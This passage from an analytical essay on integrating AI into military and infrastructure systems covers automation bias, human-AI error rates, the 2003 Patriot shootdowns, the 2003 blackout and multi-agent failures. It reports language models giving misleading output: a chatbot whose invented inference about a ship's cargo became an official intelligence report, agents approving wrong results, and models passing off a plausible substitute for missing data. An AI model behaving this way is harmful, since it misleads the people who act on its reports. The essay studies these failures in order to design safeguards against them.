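Two checks that are independent with respect to one cause of failure can still both fail from another. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for a handful of American missile launches. Forden writes that the Soviet Union then apparently put satellites into a different orbit, to watch the US missile fields from a second angle. The same glare could not affect both groups of satellites at once, but a fault in any software the two groups shared could still have affected them all. An integrator has to consider each possible cause separately, including weather, power, clocks, shared software and the enemy, and work out which checks it would defeat.

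Giving safeguards different data is usually the best way to keep them from failing together. Glare from a low sun will affect every classifier that uses the same camera, but not one that detects the sound of a drone's motors. Training data matter too, because models from two developers who bought the same image collection may have the same gaps.

A safeguard protects against errors in reasoning when it uses a different method from the component it checks. The runtime monitor that blocks shots across the runway checks a position against a fixed boundary, so it still works when the classifier is confused about a bird's shape. Two neural networks trained to do the same job offer much less protection, even if their developers worked independently.

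People outside the original team can notice what it took for granted. Hart and Goldwater recommended that the officers who judge whether an attack is under way should not be the ones who respond to it, although they admitted that the question had received little or no formal study. Separate people are of little use if they all start from the same premise. Several reviews of a target provide about as much protection as one if they all rely on the same outdated record, which is a concern in the case of the school at Minab.

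Finally, each check should be made before its result can be influenced by the other's. An operator who has already read "hostile" on the screen may look for a drone in the image instead of assessing what it shows. The same applies to a language model that receives another model's conclusion along with the evidence. The base could show the operator the image first and the label a few seconds later, if an attack leaves enough time.

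Independent checks will disagree more often than dependent ones, so the integrator needs a rule for handling disagreements. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. The base has no equivalent of a red signal, so its commander should decide in advance what to do when one check classifies a track as hostile and the other classifies it as a bird.

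## People and models deciding together

At the invented base, as in many real systems, a person makes the last check before a shot. People who defend military AI often argue that this makes the system safe, because the model only recommends and a human decides. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses disputed this argument before Congress on 16 September, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

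A *human-machine team* is a person and a machine judged by their joint output. Its best-known weakness is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms: errors of commission, in which the person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the person does nothing because the machine gave no alert. The base's classifier misses a hostile drone every two days on average, and an operator who looks up only when an alarm sounds will miss it too. The opposite weakness is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is reliable.

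### What the person needs

To catch a machine's error, a person needs independent information, enough time, the skill to judge, the authority to refuse and some reason to doubt the machine.

On a clear day, the base's operator can check an alarm through binoculars. At night, the operator may have only the display, with nothing to check the classifier's label against.

The time an operator has to check each alarm depends on how many drones the enemy sends and how close together they arrive. The base gets about 29 alarms on a typical day, or one every 49 minutes. In a raid with 100 hostile drones among 1,000 tracks, it would get 113 alarms. If they all came within an hour, the operator would have 32 seconds for each, and could check only about half of them if each check took a minute.

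Automation also takes away the practice that keeps people skilled. Hawley (2017), the author of *Patriot Wars*, worked as a psychologist with the US Army's Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years. He writes that people who mostly monitor a machine can lose basic proficiency and are slower to notice something abnormal and take over. In his experience, operators of a more automated system often need more training because they have to understand how it reaches its decisions.

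An operator may have formal authority to reject a model's recommendation but be unable to use it in practice if commanders expect agreement and criticise anyone who hesitates. A law that requires human judgment does not by itself change this or give the operator more time or information.

The last requirement, a reason to doubt, becomes harder to meet as a model improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People also need to find out when the machine was wrong. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) points out that this is nearly impossible when AI advises on whether to start a war, because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. It is easier for a base that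 shoots something down, because it can recover the wreckage and see what it hit.

Most of these conditions are outside the operator's control. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the armed forces field a system. The sensors are fixed by then, and the display mostly is, but commanders can still change training and staffing.

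### Counting the team's errors

Let e be the share of cases that the model gets wrong, a the share of its wrong outputs that the person accepts, and o the share of its right outputs that the person overrides. If there are only two possible answers, such as "hostile" and "not hostile", then

P(team wrong) = e·a + (1 − e)·o.

The first term covers model errors the person missed, and the second covers errors the person added. If there are more than two possible answers, a person can reject a wrong output and choose another wrong one, so the formula gives only a minimum for the total error.

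Suppose the operators at another invented site have worked for a year with a model that is 90% accurate. They know that it confuses gulls with drones when the sun is low, and they double-check those cases. The developer then delivers a version that is 94% accurate but makes its mistakes in cases where the operators haven't learned to expect them. The table shows what happens over 1,000 decisions.

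| Invented example | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 60 |
| Share of wrong outputs that operators accept | 20% | 60% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 | 36 |
| Right outputs overridden (2% in both cases) | 18 | 18.8 |
| Team errors | 38 | about 55 |

The new version makes 40 fewer errors, but the team makes about 17 more. The team would make as many errors as before if operators accepted 32% of the new version's wrong outputs, and they may reach that rate as they learn how it behaves. The update does harm only because the operators were good at catching the old errors. If they had accepted every output, the update would have cut the team's errors from 100 to 60.

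The formula also shows when a person improves on the model alone. That happens only if

e(1 − a) > (1 − e)·o,

which means that the person catches more errors than they add. A model that is 99% accurate makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions. An operator who overrides 2% of its right outputs adds about 20, so the team does worse than the model even if the operator catches all 10.

The count alone does not settle whether to remove the operator, because it treats all errors as equal. If the 10 errors would each destroy a medical helicopter and the 20 would each delay a shot by only a few seconds, the operator is well worth keeping. The integrator should estimate a and o separately for each type of mistake.

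### When an update changes the errors

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of updates with an online game. Paid workers had to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also ask for a calculation that always gave the right answer but earned them nothing. Accepting all of Marvin's advice earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for instance when the object was a blue square.

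Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the new version failed only on some of the objects the old version had got wrong, such as small blue squares. These workers did better than those who got no update. For others, the new version failed on objects the old one had judged correctly. They did worse than workers who kept the less accurate version, because they had to learn again where Marvin failed.

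The workers saw the result of every decision, so they could relearn within a few dozen rounds. An air defence crew might wait months for as many informative cases. The workers also had a perfect second check available, which real operators rarely have.

Bansal and colleagues measure the disruption with a *compatibility score*:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right).

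Researchers trained classifiers for three real tasks on 200 examples, then trained new ones on 5,000. For predicting which patients would die in hospital, one type of model improved from 0.68 to 0.77 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect. But the new model's compatibility score was only 0.40, which means that, by that measure, it got wrong 60% of the cases the old model had got right.

A high score can also mislead. In the invented update above, the old version was right 900 times. If all 60 of the new version's errors fall among those 900 cases, C is 840/900, or 93%, even though the operators have never seen these errors. The paper says that the score would be 0 if all the errors were new, but under its formula that happens only if the new version fails on everything the old one got right. An integrator should therefore also check what share of the new version's errors are ones the old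 version did not make.

Developers can reduce the problem by training the new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy penalty reduced accuracy more. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) fitted updates to individual users, which improved this trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. Personalized updates may suit a doctor with a personal assistant, but they are less suitable for an air defence crew because two operators could see different labels for the same drone.

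### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

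The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If people outperformed the AI, the team usually beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI outperformed people, adding them usually made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One study that used the same design for several tasks found both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
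| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the model. In the hotel review task, people changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

This is awkward for the armed forces, because they most want to use models for tasks that models do better than people. But a commander can't always know in advance whether the model or the operator will be better. A model may outperform operators in tests but judge less well than they do in the first snowfall of a new war. The experiments also used doctors, students and online workers, and the results varied widely. In more than 95% of the human-AI arrangements in the data, a person made the final decision, as in most military systems.

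Two experiments come closer to military work. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. Participants then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The probability of changing it after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. The researchers' explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, and these figures measure reliance rather than bias.

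In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the others in 9.0%. The AI's advice was wrong in about half of the trials, so the share of wrong advice that people followed, *a* in the team-error formula, was about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the others.

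Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin lean towards military training as the explanation, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common, and were much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the others managed 52%, about what guessing would give. The difference in errors remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the adjustment can't account for every difference between the groups.

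The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Only about half of the advice was correct, so taken literally, this would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes people whose first answer was already right, so it is weak evidence of aversion to advice. Neither experiment used a language model, which can defend a wrong answer in fluent prose.

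### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in all, so nearly one in five hit an ally.

Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each shot, or in an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly objects fly. Patriot covers lower altitudes, where it has to tell missiles from allied jets. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. Hawley writes that this changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which the Army used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles and was very pleased with it. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning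 of trouble, but the Army went on to shorten training and staff the crews with less experienced people.

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot missile defences operated among far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. The figures come from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. If Patriot had mistaken only one sortie in 1,000 for a missile (a hypothetical rate), it would have produced 41 false alarms for nine real attacks.

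Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second check before any shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. No launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

That precaution contributed to the second loss. Electromagnetic interference created a false missile track. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a missile and found the F-18.

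An Army board concluded that the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The commanding general of the Army's air defence centre described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" when he asked for help afterwards.

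Accounts differ on how much the crews decided. Hawley mostly blames the use of automatic mode. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified track. The difference may matter less than it seems, since Hawley himself concludes that an automated system is in effect fully automated in the hands of a poorly trained crew, whatever mode it is in.

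The Defense Science Board's 2005 review, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita summarise it, found a series of human and machine failures, including faults in Patriot's displays, software, procedures and operating philosophy. Training had emphasised "rote drills", and crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. Ding traces the losses further back, to the way the armed forces buy and develop software. These explanations are compatible, because poor software development can produce a badly designed display and poor training can teach a crew to trust it.

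### The Navy's different habits

The Navy's Aegis system can also identify and engage targets automatically, but the Navy has organised its crews to prefer human decisions. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, several qualified sailors help to identify a track even when Aegis could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning.

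That scepticism did not prevent accidents. When USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, so in the formula's terms the crew overrode a correct output. A month after Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita published their comparison, the crew of USS *Gettysburg* fired on friendly jets, wrongly believing that their recognition equipment was working.

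A handful of accidents over several decades can't show whether the Army's habits or the Navy's are safer. Comparing them would require knowing how often each service's crews faced a wrong output and caught it, and nobody records most of those occasions.

### What human review costs

People do catch machine errors. Officers at NORAD recognised within minutes that the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false, and in the bird experiment people raised the accuracy from 73% to 90%. In the invented example of an update, both teams still made fewer errors than their model would have made alone.

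But a base under attack may not have time for review. After the F-18 loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that procedure, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, no more missiles came, so the rule did no harm. Hawley also thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a mass missile attack, when people who insist on controlling every shot could be overwhelmed.

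The same choice arises at the invented base. In the one-hour raid with 113 alarms, an operator who takes a minute to check each one will get through 60 and leave 53 unchecked. If the alarms come in random order, about 45 of those 53 are real attackers. Firing on every alarm without a check would destroy 18 harmless objects. On a typical day, though, most automatic shots would hit something harmless. A commander could reasonably allow automatic firing during a raid and forbid it otherwise, with a runtime monitor protecting the runway in both cases. Someone would still have to decide when a raid had begun, and a false track could mislead that person too.

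### Which remedies have support

Training plausibly helps, but the evidence is incomplete. The West Point result is consistent with a benefit, and after 2003 the Army began teaching Patriot crews how to question the system's identifications. However, Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. He recommends long, hands-on training with difficult cases. The curve that Horowitz and Kahn found suggests that very short courses might give people just enough knowledge to become overconfident, though nobody in that study took a course.

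Hawley's account of vigilance supports limiting operators' workload. So does the survey, in which people changed their answers more often when they had less time and could see less of the aircraft. The base also needs a rule for alarms above the limit. If it limits each operator to 60 alarms an hour, for example, it could call in a second operator when more arrive, or prioritise the alarms nearest to anything a mistaken shot might kill.

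Evidence that showing a model's uncertainty helps is surprisingly weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence scores nor explanations significantly changed team performance on average. The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described an adviser as thoroughly tested, but in that experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it could not have improved their answers.

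Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing the work instead, so that the model does only the parts it is clearly better at. Only three of the experiments they collected tested this. The average result was positive, but too uncertain to rule out chance.

These studies can't confirm the popular idea that people should judge before they see the machine's answer, because everyone in both aircraft surveys judged first. Many still changed a right answer to a wrong one. Judging first also can't help an operator who can't identify the object. Its most certain benefit is a record of what the operator thought before the machine could influence them, which lets the integrator calculate a and o.

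Real errors are too rare to provide those figures quickly, so the integrator has to stage some. Operators could work through recorded tracks that include known model mistakes, using a training system disconnected from the live one to avoid a repeat of NORAD's 1979 false alarm. Repeating the exercise before each update would have shown that operators accepted 60% of the new version's mistakes, and the site could have kept the old version until operators had practised with the new one.

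## Errors that spread through organisations, networks and power grids

When an operator accepts a model's mistake, someone else usually relies on the result. If the operator at the invented base reports a large bird as an attack drone, nearby bases may raise their alert level and a headquarters may send up aircraft. A sequence like this, in which one part's error or failure causes errors or failures in others, is called a *cascade*. In a common-cause failure, by contrast, a single cause affects several parts directly.

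Cascades spread further when parts are *tightly coupled*, meaning that a change in one quickly affects the next, with little slack to absorb it. A base with a month's stock of interceptors is loosely coupled to the factory that makes them, because it can keep fighting if the factory closes for a week. An electricity grid is tightly coupled, because it stores little energy and must match supply to demand from second to second. Faster cascades are also more dangerous because they leave people less time to step in.

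*Feedback* occurs when a part's output comes back to it as input, which can strengthen the original error. Suppose the base's false report puts three neighbouring bases on alert, and the operator then hears about those alerts. If the operator is not told why the bases are on alert, the news seems to confirm the false report. The operator would not be misled if the message included where the information came from.

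### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of Three Mile Island, that some accidents are inevitable. He described systems by how tightly coupled they are and by their *interactive complexity*, meaning how far their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department does not need an immediate response. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

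He also thought that good management could not solve the problem. Complex systems need people close to the trouble to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need central control and rehearsed responses, and an organisation can't fully do both. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, including US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They argue, against Perrow, that such organisations can combine central control with local decision-making. Their 1987 article on carriers, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describes crews who follow rank and written procedure in routine work but let whoever knows most take charge when work speeds up. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing.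 Crews train constantly, and several people watch each critical step.

Leveson and three colleagues later objected that these organisations are less tightly coupled than they look, since a carrier can wave off a landing and air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart. Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near-accidents, even in an organisation with strict discipline and plenty of money, and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better. But Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that a complex system with no accidents so far will eventually have one.

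The *Gettysburg* shootdown gives some support to both theories. By the Navy's account, the carrier group lacked the joint training and mutual checking that the Berkeley researchers admired, and a group with those habits might have held its fire. But the Navy knew the value of those habits and still sent the ships to war without them, so an integrator can't assume that every unit will have them. Slack is safer to rely on, because both theories agree that it helps and a designer can build some of it in.

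### A report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly led armed Americans to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and everything public about it comes from their unnamed sources.

The incident began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, its list of cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst asked a chatbot about this material, and the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and concluded that the cargo was components for a nuclear weapons programme. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst supplied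 this mixture to the chatbot. The difference matters for prevention because a chatbot that finds its own evidence can bring in material the analyst has never seen.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's count of the sources for each claim. Four sources described the plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said that military planes were in the air. Officials looked into the report more closely only just before the operation, when they found that the analyst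 had used a chatbot and discovered the mistake about the cargo.

Each handover removed information the next person needed to judge the claim. The chatbot's answer was an inference from a document, and a careful reader might have asked how the chatbot got from a list of goods to nuclear components. The second use of AI turned that inference into a finding in an official format. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the result as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. That trust had some basis when a proper report took an analyst hours to write, because the analyst had a chance to notice a weak argument. A chatbot can produce the same format in seconds, whether or not anybody has examined the argument.

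Nobody has published what led officials to take the second look, or which checks the report had already passed. TechRadar adds that it is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to its questions. Only one source called the report "entirely false". The broad outline is credible, since four people described it, but they may have heard parts of it from each other.

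Global Times' *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), an account in a Chinese state newspaper, relays a good objection from social media users, who accuse the US military of blaming AI for old weaknesses in its own analysis. They cite the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion and the mistaken bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, both long before chatbots. An analyst in 1998 could also have misread a manifest, and officers could have believed the analyst.

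AI probably lets more people make such a mistake, and make it faster. Some intelligence officials told CNN that the technology puts pressure on analysts to produce reports faster, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Several sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough checking, and one source said that chatbots' false statements had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community. Officials also said that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying their output. A commander who receives a report from another command therefore can't assume that anyone has checked it to their own staff's standard.

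### One source counted twice

News outlets in several countries repeated CNN's story within a day or so. A reader who finds six articles about the ship may feel surer of the story than a reader who finds one, but all six rely on the same few people. Intelligence agencies have the same problem and call it *circular reporting*.

The effect on a decision can be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that a commander thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain ship carries nuclear components. An intercepted message then arrives that is 20 times more likely if the ship does carry them than if it does not. As with the classifier's alarms, the commander multiplies the odds by this likelihood ratio:

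(1 / 99) × 20 = 20 / 99, or about 17%.

Now suppose a second agency reports the same intercepted message in different words, and the commander takes it for separate evidence:

(1 / 99) × 20 × 20 = 400 / 99, or about 80%.

A third copy would raise the figure to 99%. The correct figure stays at 17% however many copies arrive. Once the commander has the message, a copy is just as likely to arrive whether or not the ship carries the components, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A commander who would send a boarding party at a probability of 50% would send one here because of a clerical mistake.

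The ratio for a partly independent report falls in between. If a second analyst examined the same message and could have rejected it, the analyst's agreement might have a ratio of 2, which would raise the probability from 17% to 29%.

Something similar helped produce the Iraq intelligence that Global Times' readers mentioned. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that US defence intelligence had sent out almost 100 reports from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who invented his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. The number of reports made the weapons programme look well documented, even though they all came from one weak source.

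Nothing published suggests that anybody counted evidence twice in the case of the Chinese ship. But language models make that mistake easier to make because they are good at rewording. Software can detect two identical paragraphs, but two summaries of one message may have hardly a phrase in common. If an analyst's AI-written report enters a database that other chatbots search, a chatbot can cite the report as support for the claim it was based on.

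The remedy is to give each original observation a permanent number and pass that number along with every claim that depends on the observation. The counter-drone system's stricter message already does this in the field that lists the inputs used. A program can then count the distinct observations behind a conclusion instead of the documents. Agencies that need to hide a source's identity can use a meaningless number, although recipients can still see which reports come from the same person. The number also has to stay attached when a model rewrites the text, and ordinary software can ensure this more dependably than the model.

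### Agents that read each other's output

In the ship case, a person carried the chatbot's answer from one step to the next. Developers increasingly connect language models directly, so that one agent plans the work, others carry it out and another checks the result. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of how such systems fail. An early version covered five software frameworks and 150 tasks. The later version, as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises it, examined more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven frameworks. It sorted the failures into 14 kinds, which fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result.

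*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same list and gives a share for each kind of failure. Agents rarely withheld information from each other (0.8%) or ignored what another agent had told them (1.9%). They more often accepted something they should have questioned, either by acting on an unclear instruction without asking about it (6.8%) or by approving a wrong result (9.1%). The paper also found that checking failures strongly predicted that the whole task would fail.

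Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models will not be enough, because even an organisation of capable individuals can fail if its structure is flawed. They draw on Perrow for this point, and on the Berkeley researchers for the hope that good structure can help. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that clearer roles and changes to how the agents worked together were not enough either. Part of the conclusion may soon be out of date, since newer models make fewer mistakes for others to pass on. The part about structure is likely to last longer, because a checking agent that sees only another agent's summary cannot find an error in evidence it never receives.

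*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that about 75% of failures were silent, meaning that the agents finished normally and returned a plausible but useless answer. An integrator who counts only explicit errors would therefore miss most failures.

Individual models contribute to this by covering gaps in their information. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 records of models using software tools and describes models replacing a missing item with a plausible alternative. A model asked about a supplier that is not in the database, for example, might report on one with a similar name. The chatbot in the Chinese case may have done something like this with an entry it could not identify, but outsiders cannot tell without its output.

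Discussion between agents can correct mistakes but can also produce false agreement. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which pressure to agree during a debate suppressed correct minority views, and another in which one agent with the same tools and documents often did as well as a team, at much lower cost. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) traces how errors spread through discussions and how agents sometimes recover. But it examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often agents catch each other's mistakes.

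For a military integrator, the simplest protection against cascading errors may be to use fewer agents. Where several are necessary, the agent that checks the work should receive the original evidence. *DCFA* (2026) notes that cascading errors are a particular problem in tasks that are long or involve a lot of interaction. Much of a headquarters' work during a war is like this.

### How far a failure spreads

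Physical failures spread too, and a simple model shows how suddenly they can get out of hand. Suppose each failure in a network causes R further failures on average. The first failure causes R more, those cause R² in the next round, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R).

The average cascade involves 5 failures when R is 0.8 and 20 when R is 0.95. If R is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade may spread until everything that can fail has failed.

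A small change in the network can produce that difference. For example, if each failed power line in a grid pushes extra current onto 10 others, and each of those then has an 8% chance of failing, R is 10 × 0.08 = 0.8. If slightly heavier loading raises that chance to 9.5%, R rises to 0.95 and the average cascade becomes four times as large.

The people running the grid might not notice. The last column of the table gives the share of cascades that stop at the first failure, which is e⁻ᴿ if further failures happen at random and independently (a Poisson distribution).

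| R | Average number of failures | Cascades that stop at the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

Between 0.8 and 0.99 the average grows twentyfold, while the share of incidents that end at once falls only from 45% to 37%. Most of the increase comes from a few very large cascades. A company with a good record of small incidents could therefore move much closer to a disaster over ten years with little change in that record.

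### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario lost electricity. The US and Canadian governments set up a joint task force, which in its 2004 final report traced the blackout to northern Ohio and the control room of the power company FirstEnergy.

Some time after 2:14 p.m., the software that warned FirstEnergy's operators of trouble on the grid stopped working. Programmers later traced the fault to a rare timing error, in which two processes tried to change the same data at once. The operators got no message that the alarms had failed, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was normal. At 2:41 the computer running the software failed. A backup computer took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later, so having a backup helped the company almost not at all. Technicians restarted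 the computers but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major power lines sagged into trees that the company had not trimmed enough, and shut down. None was carrying more than its rated load. Each loss moved current onto the remaining lines, which grew hotter and sagged lower. Other companies telephoned to say that something was wrong, but the operators trusted their screens. The regional coordinator, which was responsible for watching the wider grid, could not help much either. One of its main analysis tools was not working for much of the afternoon, partly because an engineer had switched off its automatic updates to fix a problem and forgotten to switch them back on.

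At about 4:06 another major line, from Sammis to Star, disconnected. Its protective relay, a device that cuts off a line when it detects a short circuit, had responded to heavy current and low voltage as if they were a short circuit. Similar disconnections followed across the region. By 4:13 most of the cascade was over, and more than 500 generating units had shut down. The relays and generators mostly worked as designed, disconnecting to protect equipment, but this removed power and lines that the rest of the grid needed.

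The branching model fits the first hour of this cascade better than the last seven minutes. It assumes that R stays constant, but in a real grid R rises as each loss leaves fewer lines to carry the load. While R was still low, the operators could have lowered it further by deliberately cutting off some customers, but after 4:06 no person could have acted fast enough. The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have averted the blackout. Those 1,500 megawatts were about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts the region eventually lost.

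The alarm failure therefore did its damage by keeping the operators from acting during the slow part of the cascade, when there was still time. If the system had sent a regular test signal and shown a large warning on the screen whenever the signal stopped, the operators would have known in time that their alarms had failed.

### AI in the control room

The software that failed in 2003 was conventional, and AI could have helped. A model that compared the telephone calls and voltages with the lack of alarms might have detected the inconsistency by 3:05. Models can also test thousands of possible failures much faster than older programs, and propose which customers to disconnect first.

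AI could make cascades worse mainly by working well, with every model meeting its specification. A better forecast of demand and weather lets a company run its power lines closer to their limits, which saves money and can postpone building new ones. Each line then has less room for the current from a failed neighbour, which raises R. If companies in a region buy the same forecasting model, they may also run short of power at the same time. Batteries and car chargers that respond to the same automatic price signal can all switch on at once.

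In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. *Operational technology* is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, such as a valve in a waterworks or a switch on a power grid. The guidance asks operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only where it has a clear benefit, set rules for it, test it, keep human oversight and make sure the system can fail safely. It advises against letting language models make safety decisions. It recommends sending data out of the control network to the model, so that the model does not need a permanent connection back in. It also warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

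These are sensible precautions, and the one-way flow of data is probably the most valuable because it prevents a model from operating a switch by mistake. Human oversight is a weaker protection, since FirstEnergy had people in the control room all afternoon but they lacked the information they needed. The guidance is also voluntary and mainly addresses the owner of each plant, while the 2003 cascade spread across many companies. When one company runs its lines with less slack, it raises the risk for its neighbours, who have no say in the decision. The same applies to a military base that buys its electricity from that grid. The base can at least depend less on the grid by keeping generators and fuel, provided that somebody has tested whether the radar keeps running during the changeover.

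### When opposing systems react to each other

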